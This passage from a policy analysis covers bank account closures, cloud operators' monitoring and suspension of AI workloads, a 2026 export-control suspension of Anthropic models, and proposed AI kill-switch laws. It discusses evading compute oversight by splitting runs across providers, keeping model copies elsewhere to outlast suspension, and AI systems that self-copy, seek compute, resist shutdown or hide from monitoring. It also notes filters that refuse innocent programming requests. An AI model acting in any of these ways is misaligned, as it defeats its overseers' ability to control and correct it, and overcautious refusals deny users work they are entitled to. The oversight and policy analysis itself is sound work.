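Ten of the 11 institutions GAO reviewed did not charge customers directly for compliance, but all except the largest bank avoided some products, places or customers that were expensive to monitor. Five didn't offer online banking or didn't let people open accounts online. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses. One small bank decided not to open a branch near a college because monitoring the many international students there would have cost too much.

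Suppose a check-cashing shop pays its bank $2,000 a year in fees. Each year it sets off 100 alerts, which cost $500 in total to review, and needs a site visit and an annual review, which together cost $3,000. The bank loses $1,500 a year on the account and will probably close it, even if the bank is certain that the shop is honest. A shield against lawsuits would not save the account, because the loss doesn't depend on the risk of a suit. A higher fee might save it. One credit union in the study charged money services businesses a monthly fee to recover some of the cost of monitoring them, and kept them as customers. An extra $150 a month from the shop would turn the bank's loss into a profit of $300 a year.

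Broader surveys suggest that such closures are common. In a 2019 report on money-transfer companies, GAO found that 40 of the 86 responding banks that served these companies had closed at least one such company's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. The banks often said that compliance had made the company unprofitable as a customer or that the company hadn't supplied the information they needed. Some also worried that these companies attracted attention from regulators.

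GAO found the same worry among banks near the border with Mexico, which handle a lot of cash and cross-border payments and must monitor accounts more closely. Reg Report (2018) estimates that 80 percent of these banks, plus or minus 11 percentage points, limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew more regulatory oversight.

Both surveys count banks, so a bank that closed one account counts the same as a bank that closed 50. They also don't show how many of the rejected customers were honest, or how many found another bank.

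FinCEN's 2026 proposal to shift banks' resources toward higher-risk customers could make this problem worse for some of those customers. Banks could spend less on ordinary customers, but money transmitters and similar businesses might become even more expensive to serve.

### The dispute over political closures

Some customers say banks dropped them because of their politics. In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, which directed banking regulators to look for "politicized or unlawful debanking." According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026), the order defines this as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavors for political reasons.

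The OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks it supervises and published preliminary findings in December 2025. Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor, called the findings a "nothing burger" in comments reported by Banking Dive. He argued that the OCC had found extra scrutiny of certain industries but no denials of service, and that the banks had acted legally.

The final report, published on October 14, 2026, included more examples. WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan Chase, closed the accounts of several merchants selling Trump merchandise, and some banks turned away Democratic-leaning organizations, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*. JPMorgan said WePay's processes had fallen short of its expectations and that the business no longer operates.

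The OCC mainly blamed banks' policies about "reputation risk," the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity. Banks applied these policies without clear standards and restricted industries such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC also thought small businesses might have suffered more because banks made exceptions for lucrative customers.

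There is stronger evidence that political closures happened than of how often they did. The OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints but only hundreds of individual decisions, and said it couldn't measure the full extent of the problem. It did not conclude that any bank had broken the law or used the BSA as a pretext. Consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem, according to Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. JPMorgan told Bloomberg that years of regulators second-guessing banks had contributed to "a culture of caution."

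It can be hard to tell whether a bank closed an account for political reasons or because of cost. A bank concerned only with cost should keep a customer who pays enough to cover the monitoring, while a bank acting on political dislike might refuse her however much she pays. The exceptions for lucrative customers suggest that money mattered even under the reputation policies. But the banks were also weighing pressure from activists, shareholders and politicians, so the exceptions don't show that monitoring costs caused the other refusals.

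Regulators have begun to penalize banks for wrongly dropping customers, although banks usually worry more about keeping risky ones. When a bank applies for certain approvals, the OCC may now consider whether it has closed accounts for political reasons, and the CFPB said it would investigate the banks in the report. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC barred their examiners from criticizing banks over reputation risk. That removes one reason to drop an unpopular customer, but it doesn't reduce the cost of monitoring a check casher.

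The OCC also criticized banks for explaining closures badly, and did not accept SAR secrecy as a full excuse. In September 2026, it and other agencies clarified that banks may generally discuss the underlying transactions with a customer as long as they don't reveal a SAR or whether one exists. A customer who knows which payments worried the bank can try to explain them.

State fair-access laws have had some effect too. After Florida and other states passed them, many banks replaced industry bans with "heightened" reviews. Those reviews also cost money, so a bank could still close a small gun shop's account because it earns too little from the shop to cover them.

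## What cloud operators can see and stop today

A cloud operator can learn a lot about a workload without opening the customer's files, because it needs much of this information for billing and keeping its machines running. It knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, how much power they drew and how much data moved between them. Heim and colleagues concluded that this is probably enough to identify a very large training run and estimate its size. The operator can't tell from this information whether the finished model will be dangerous.

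### What an operator can measure

Billing records are the hardest to fake. A customer can give a false name or hide its location, but it can't easily disguise that it rented 10,000 chips for a month. Power and network measurements are somewhat less reliable, since a customer could rewrite its program to produce a misleading pattern, though the program would probably run more slowly. Some operators also record how busy each chip is and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators in 2023 and 2024 and found that operators often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

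Training and inference differ in how they use chips and networks. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them all steadily busy, and pass data among them in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. Inference must receive requests and return answers, so it has more outside traffic, which tends to follow its users' habits.

Software can learn to recognize these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power use alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary much more.

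Even software that is 95 percent accurate would produce mostly false alarms if an operator used it on every customer's jobs. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 frontier runs and 499 other jobs, so fewer than 4 percent of its alerts are correct. If the operator first excludes customers with too few chips for a frontier run, and 200 jobs remain, the software flags the same 19 runs and only 9 other jobs, so about two-thirds of its alerts are correct. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking large customers to declare what they are running, so that the software only has to check their answers.

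To estimate how much computing a customer has used, the operator multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and the share of their capacity in use. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. At 40 percent of capacity, it would perform about 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required reports. The customer may have divided that computing among several models, so the total is an upper limit for any one of them.

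A developer could also train a model for a month with each of three operators, so that none sees the full amount of computing. Bank customers split up cash deposits for the same reason. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer computes as well as how much, because a frontier developer that keeps changing operators still needs an unusually large cluster each time. Operators would also have to report in a standard format so that someone could add up a developer's computing across them.

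### What an operator can't see

An operator normally can't see a customer's code, its training data or the questions people ask its model. A training run for a customer-service assistant could have the same power and network use as a run of the same size for a model that helps people break into computers.

An operator's limited view of its customers' workloads also limits what it can stop. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a particular customer as highly feasible, since operators already do it. They judged that an operator could not yet cut off a particular model, or one behaving dangerously, without looking at the customer's code or data. An operator told to shut down every copy of a model would have to know which customers were running it.

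Confidential computing makes it even harder for operators to look inside workloads. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or moving over a network, but a computer usually has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing does that work in a sealed part of the hardware that even the operator's staff can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Google's documentation recommends it for AI.

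Confidential computing shouldn't affect the records that matter most for spotting large training runs. The operator still assigns the chips, charges for them and supplies the electricity, and it can still turn them off. But it can no longer look inside a suspicious job for an innocent explanation, the way a bank analyst looks through a customer's transactions.

Honest customers might eventually use the same hardware to prove that they had run a certain safety test, or had not trained on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. Customers with something to hide would have no reason to volunteer such proof, so an operator would probably have to require it before renting out a large cluster.

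### Where an operator can cut a workload off

An operator can stop an entire account or act more narrowly. It can disable particular credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program into an account. It can also stop a single virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one.

| What the operator cuts off | What the customer loses | What can keep running |
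|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything it runs with that operator, and usually access to its stored data | Anything it runs elsewhere |
| Credential | Access for whoever uses that password or key | Jobs that have already started |
| Virtual machine | The job on that machine, including unsaved work | The customer's other machines |
| Network connection | Contact with users and outside systems | The job itself |
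| Facility | Everything in the building, along with other customers' work | Copies in other data centers |

The best way to intervene depends on the danger. Cutting outside connections may be the fastest way to contain an AI system that is trying to copy itself to other computers, and it leaves the machine's memory intact for investigators. It would do little to stop a training run, which hardly needs the internet, so the operator would have to stop the machines or break the links between them. Heim and colleagues also mention milder steps, such as slowing a customer's job or giving it fewer chips until the customer gets regulatory approval.

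Lifting one restriction doesn't necessarily lift the others. *Google suspended SSLMate's Cloud account again* describes how SSLMate, which sells security certificates for websites, regained access to Google's control panel but found two of its projects still suspended, including one that its customers' connections depended on. The company lost access to the control panel again the next day.

Shutting down a whole facility harms many people who have nothing to do with the suspicious customer. An accidental power failure at a Google site in London on October 20, 2026, gives some idea of the effects. It disrupted the banking app Revolut, and customers of Lloyds and HSBC reported trouble making payments, according to Cybernews' *Google Cloud outage LIVE* (2026). Some services stayed down after the power problem ended.

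None of these measures affects copies the customer keeps elsewhere. In 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The fund would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

An outside backup, which is good practice for a pension fund, can also help someone running a dangerous model get around a suspension, because a finished model is a set of files that can be stored with one operator and run with another. The operator that suspends the model may never know that a copy exists elsewhere. Suspension should therefore work better against frontier training, which needs a cluster that few operators can provide, than against a finished model that runs on a handful of chips.

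### What the operators' terms allow

Cloud operators already rely on their contracts to suspend customers on suspicion, as banks do to freeze accounts. According to Lu, Amazon's acceptable use policy forbids using its cloud for fraud or to encourage violence, terrorism or "other serious harm," and lets Amazon investigate suspected violations. Google's policy forbids illegal activity and spreading viruses. An operator could argue that a dangerous AI workload breaks rules like these, but a suspension would be easier to defend if the policy specified what makes a workload dangerous.

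The same companies promise not to look at customers' data in most circumstances. Amazon doesn't access it without consent unless the law requires it to. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and gives data to governments only in response to a valid legal demand, such as a court order. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. An operator may therefore be allowed to suspend a customer for breaking its rules but not to search the customer's data for evidence of the violation.

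Google publishes the most detail about how it handles suspected abuse. It says it notifies affected customers of problems such as leaked credentials, malware, phishing and cryptocurrency mining. It normally emails a warning that explains the problem and how to fix it. If the customer doesn't respond in time, Google may suspend the project, which is a set of machines, data and settings that the customer manages together. The customer can appeal, and Google usually answers within two business days. A project suspended on a Friday evening could therefore stay suspended until Tuesday, even if the appeal succeeds.

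Whether a suspension can be reversed also depends on what happens to the stored data. Under Google's *Project suspension guidelines*, a project can be marked for deletion if its owners' accounts no longer exist, but not because those accounts are suspended. Google makes exceptions, for example for projects with recent activity. A law requiring operators to suspend dangerous workloads could also require them to keep the data, so that a customer suspended by mistake would lose time but still have the model.

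Google added safeguards to its process for suspending cloud customers in 2018, after it shut down a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and many solar plants across eight countries. Google had detected "potential suspicious activity" and gave the owner three business days to resolve it before it would delete the project. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018), Google then promised to stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who pay offline. Established customers who pay online would get a delay before suspension, and a second person would review the suspension of any other customer.

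### Google's suspension of Railway

On May 19, 2026, an automated system at Google suspended Railway, a company that runs software for about three million users. Railway spent about $2 million a month with Google's cloud business, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*.

Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), says that Google suspended Railway by mistake during an automated action that covered many accounts, and did not contact individual customers beforehand. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers found the cause at 22:19. The report dates the suspension to 22:20, so at least one of these times must be wrong.

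Google restored access to the account at 22:29, less than 20 minutes after suspending it, but Railway's machines stayed off and its disks weren't ready until 23:54. Network service returned at about 01:30, and Railway then had to restart its systems gradually so that the backlog of jobs wouldn't overwhelm them. Railway counted the main outage as lasting about eight hours, until 06:14.

The outage also affected software on machines that Google didn't control. Railway ran some customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own computers, but the system that directed internet traffic there depended on Google. When the temporary copy of the routing information on Railway's equipment expired, users could no longer reach this software, even though it was still running.

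Google issued no public statement explaining the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that Google had detected a surge in abuse across many accounts, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. The reported warning conflicts with Railway's description of events, unless Google warned only some customers.

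It is also unclear how quickly Google got involved during the outage. A Railway engineer complained that Google's support staff took nearly an hour to engage, but Railway's timeline shows that its Google account manager was involved at 22:22 and that access was restored seven minutes later. The engineer may have meant help with the machines and network, which took much longer to recover.

Railway's customers couldn't retrieve their database backups while its control panel was down. InfoQ reported that one customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Another, youngsuk-kim, asked Railway for credits or a refund in *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*. These customers had a contract with Railway but not necessarily with Google, so even those with a good claim might have been able to sue only Railway. Railway's report accepts responsibility for depending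 so heavily on one supplier and does not mention compensation from Google.

At $2 million a month, eight hours of Railway's business was worth about $22,000 to Google, probably far less than the outage cost Railway and its users. Google could lose much more later, because Railway announced that it would redesign its systems and use Google only as a backup. That puts much of the $24 million a year Railway pays Google at risk. Google would lose very little if a small customer left.

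The suspension has the same weakness as Bank of America's fraud filter, because a computer acted against many customers before a person had looked at each case. It isn't clear whether Google's 2018 promises still applied or covered customers like Railway. But a person checking the largest accounts first might have noticed that shutting down Railway, a major client, would affect millions of people.

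Google corrected its mistake far faster than Bank of America did, but the damage still lasted for hours. A deadline like Britain's seven working days would have made no difference. A rule for cloud suspensions would have to apply until the customer's service works again and require the operator to help restart it.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

A simpler duty would be to find out who is renting the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require this for customers who use more than a set amount of computing. Operators would verify those customers' identities, keep records, report any customers who matched a government description of high risk, and deny access to those the government considered a threat. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly revise the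 threshold, because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a comparable model.

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned about a gap in export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim argued that a ban would push customers toward foreign operators, whereas renting gives the United States some control. Unlike a seller, who can't recall exported chips, an operator can cut off a tenant at any time.

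Identity checks might also catch an AI system acting without an owner. Egan and Heim noted that a system behaving like a computer worm might try to obtain more computing power. If the operator has to confirm that a real person or company holds each large account, the system would need to steal or fake an identity first. But a check at sign-up won't detect a legitimate customer whose model becomes dangerous later.

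In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further in some ways. It would have required US cloud operators and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer used. Operators would also have had to report the name, address, payment details and internet addresses of any foreign customer they knew was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, the Commerce Secretary would have decided which models had that potential.

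The rule would have let the government order an operator to restrict foreign customers, or a whole country, with a record of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. It would not have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later, and it didn't cover US customers, as Heim and colleagues pointed out.

In 2023, before the proposal, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the President, criticized the idea of checking every foreign customer. It said the checks would be ineffective against cyber threats, harm privacy and make US operators less competitive. Hackers can use stolen identities, and honest foreign customers who dislike the paperwork can choose non-US operators. These objections are weaker against Egan and Heim's version, which would cover only the few customers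 who rent enough chips for frontier training.

The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from the first Trump administration and Executive Order 14110 from the Biden administration. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not necessarily for the identity checks. Lu still described the rule as a draft in fall 2025.

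### When monitoring becomes a government search

Requiring operators to watch their customers could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. A private company can usually search its own systems and tell the police what it finds. But if the company is searching on the government's behalf, courts treat it as a government agent and the Fourth Amendment applies.

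Banks rarely face this problem because the Constitution gives customers little privacy in their bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in records such as checks and deposit slips, because they have already shared that information with the bank. In 1979, the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

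Lu expects courts to treat a cloud customer's payment records and computing use in much the same way. The customer's code and training data are different, especially if the customer encrypted them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them. Lu argues that encrypted cloud data deserves at least as much protection, since the customer has deliberately kept it from the operator. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message doesn't create a right to privacy, just as writing it in a foreign language doesn't.

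The best guide to when an operator becomes a government agent comes from cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to search for them. In a 2020 case, also called *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law compelled the scan. Another court accepted Facebook's statement that it scanned for its own business reasons.

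A rule that made cloud operators report only what they already knew, like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would probably pass this test. A rule that required them to examine customers' code or training data would be much riskier. The large operators don't appear to do this now and have designed their systems to prevent it, so they would struggle to claim that they had started for business reasons. Their acceptable use policies would be weak evidence of such reasons if they began enforcing them only when a new law took effect.

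If an operator's software flags a training run and no employee examines it, investigators who open the customer's files may learn more than the operator did. Two federal appeals courts have found that this kind of follow-up went beyond the company's own search, and two others have allowed it. Having an employee check each alert would reduce the legal risk, but it costs more and may be impossible if the data is encrypted.

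Operators could use their contracts to ask customers to consent to monitoring. Courts disagree about whether customers give up constitutional privacy rights by accepting a company's terms of service. Consent is most convincing when the terms clearly say that the company will search customers' data and help law enforcement, but the big operators promise nearly the opposite in their current terms.

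Lu also sees a free-speech problem in forcing operators to write software that decrypts customers' data, because US courts have often treated computer code as speech. Requiring operators to report plain facts, such as the number of chips a customer used, would be easier to defend than asking them to judge whether a model could be used maliciously. Operators can still see such facts when customers use confidential computing.

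These arguments concern monitoring. Halting a workload reveals nothing about the customer, but if the government ordered an operator to halt one, the customer could still argue that the government needed a warrant. The charity KindHearts made that argument when the government blocked its assets.

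## Government orders to stop an AI system

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two AI models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government sent the order to the developer rather than to a cloud operator, but customers lost service as suddenly as if someone had shut off the machines.

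### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both are built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, found a way around some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that other companies' models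 worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

The two sides' accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

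The trigger was the user's identity, as in sanctions law, but the government supplied no list of names. Anthropic would have had to identify every foreigner among its users, and some of its own employees were foreign too. An internet address may suggest that a user is in Ohio, but it can't show whether she is a US citizen. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for cutting off everyone: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With weeks to prepare, Anthropic might have been able to ask customers for documents.

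Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter allowing this left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there separately.

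### Whether the danger justified the order

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing that people couldn't already get from other models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

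Officials had concerns beyond the bypass. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that the government wanted to strengthen its own defenses before models that powerful spread. The government's trust in Anthropic was already low. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off that firm's access when asked. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

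Anthropic has the stronger argument about the reported bypass. Much of the evidence comes from its own tests, but Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center also agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. That doesn't fully answer the government's broader concern. If Mythos can do things other models can't, only a filter keeps the public from those abilities, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a much wider bypass eventually. Officials could reasonably want more time, although a ban on every foreigner was a crude way to get it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

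Nobody specified at the start what would end the suspension. The administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that an official later said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government's security systems were stronger, perhaps for a few weeks. In the end, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and faster reports of serious bypasses.

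The new filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Programmers with no interest in hacking therefore still bear some of the burden of satisfying the government, even though the order has ended.

### Doubts about the legal basis

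Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is informed" letter, a notice under the Export Control Reform Act that one company needs a license for a particular item. The government did not need a court's approval to send it. Ten days earlier, the President had issued an executive order on testing advanced models, but it was voluntary and deliberately avoided licensing.

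Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export." The rule makes sense when an engineer hands over a blueprint, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention individual answers. The Commerce Department could have argued that some answers contain controlled technology, but it would have had to specify which. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." He also thought it might violate the First Amendment, because courts have sometimes treated published computer code as speech.

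Anthropic obeyed anyway and called for a clear process set out in a statute. Like the Canadian banks in 2022, it couldn't easily wait for a judge to rule on the order, but it had no immunity clause like theirs.

### What customers lost, and whom they could sue

Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order on June 23. It had built Fable 5 into its product, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company that falls behind in AI can't catch up, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked a judge to cancel the order, and the government withdrew it a week later.

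Legion's loss was probably real, but it is hard to accept that it was "existential". Gizmodo calculated in *Someone Is Suing the U.S* that Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. The suspension could have done more damage a year later, when more companies would have relied on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig warned that some business software automatically switches to the newest model, so a company might lose a service without knowing that it used Fable 5. Subscribers also got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back*.

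Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* noted that Anthropic is not a defendant in the case. But Legion claimed "a contractual right and license" to use the model in its complaint, quoted in News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026). Another customer could have made the same claim against Anthropic.

The company's protection against such a suit was uncertain. Greenberg Traurig and Axios mention no immunity in their accounts of the order. Anthropic probably couldn't have used the sanctions shield, because Lutnick's letter invoked a statute other than IEEPA.

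Ordinary contract law would have protected Anthropic more against claims from foreign customers than from Americans. Courts generally excuse a company from a promise that a government order forbids it to keep, which would give Anthropic a strong defense against a Canadian customer in Toronto. But the order did not forbid it to serve an American in Ohio. Anthropic cut her off because it couldn't distinguish her from a foreigner, so it would have to prove that it had no practical alternative, or rely on any terms in her contract that let it suspend service. If a judge later found the whole order invalid, the defense against the Canadian customer might also become harder to make.

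A shield that covered only what the order required would leave the same gap. The broader wording that protected Bank of America in *Nia* would suit this case better. But if Anthropic had been shielded, American customers could have sued only the government for a loss that the order did not strictly require.

Amazon's role in the case was more like a bank filing a report than a bank freezing assets, because Amazon told the government about another company's product and officials decided what to do. The SAR shield covers only financial institutions, so Amazon would have needed some other defense if Anthropic or its customers had sued over the report.

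### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A month later, Representative Ted Lieu proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, a specific power to stop AI systems.

The bill covers only companies that operate an advanced AI system, or a larger system that contains one, and offer that AI to others, for example through a website or a connection for other companies' software. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system counts as advanced if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

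A company that only rents out chips would probably fall outside the bill, because its customer operates the AI and offers it to users. A cloud operator that also sells access to models running on its own machines could be covered if it earns enough from those sales. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so a later rule might cover chip rental.

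The revenue condition may also exclude new models. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means each model separately, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before 2027. Lieu probably intended the phrase to mean all of a company's advanced AI, which would avoid this problem.

Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to an older version. The bill doesn't specifically mention stopping a training run. It also doesn't require a company to use these controls on its own suspicion because, as with stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act, the duty to have them is separate from any duty to use them.

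Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, half the time a bank usually gets for a SAR. The term includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also includes interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that last category could include an AI assistant that ignores an instruction while working on a hospital's records. Events during structured testing don't count, but it's unclear whether that exclusion applies if a system under test attacks computers outside the test.

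Such a loose definition could lead to defensive reporting, but a company reporting its own model has more to lose than a bank reporting a customer. Suppose a report costs $20,000 to prepare, and missing one would bring the maximum penalty for 30 days, or $60 million. If preparation were the only cost, the company should report any event with more than about a 0.03 percent chance of being a covered incident. If each report also carried a 1 percent chance of a shutdown that would cost the company $50 million, the expected cost of reporting would rise by $500,000 and the threshold would rise to about 0.9 percent. A company that expected most reports to lead to a shutdown order might not report even quite serious events.

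The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, and the action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The bill would not have authorized the June order against Anthropic, because people had bypassed a safeguard and nobody had reported that the model itself was out of control. But the bill doesn't limit export controls, so the government could still use those controls in a similar case.

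A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail and the system would stay off. Under Britain's consent rule, by contrast, the money is released if officials don't answer in time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order, and it gives customers no right to appeal.

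Most violations could bring a penalty of up to $2 million a day. For violations of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order, the maximum is $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would take in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. A good-faith effort to comply can reduce a penalty but doesn't excuse the violation. A company can avoid liability for a trivial violation or a technical defect if it fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

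The bill as introduced doesn't protect a company from customers' lawsuits. A company that suspends a model under an order could argue that it had no choice, but one that acts before any order would have to rely on its contracts. Since the bill also has no penalty for waiting, a company that sees early signs of danger might decide it is safer to wait for the Secretary's order. A legal shield for early, reasonable suspensions would make such delays less likely, though it wouldn't replace the revenue lost during a suspension.

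### A British power over data centers

In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, wrote amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would have put duties directly on data center operators. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would have let the government make regulations allowing a minister to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one.

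The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Unlike Lieu's bill, the amendment doesn't require anyone to have died or the system to have escaped control, so a person deliberately using an AI system for a cyberattack could be enough.

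Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure communication channels with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense, though the amendment doesn't set the punishment. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offense or was about to, officials could receive powers to close the premises or turn off the systems.

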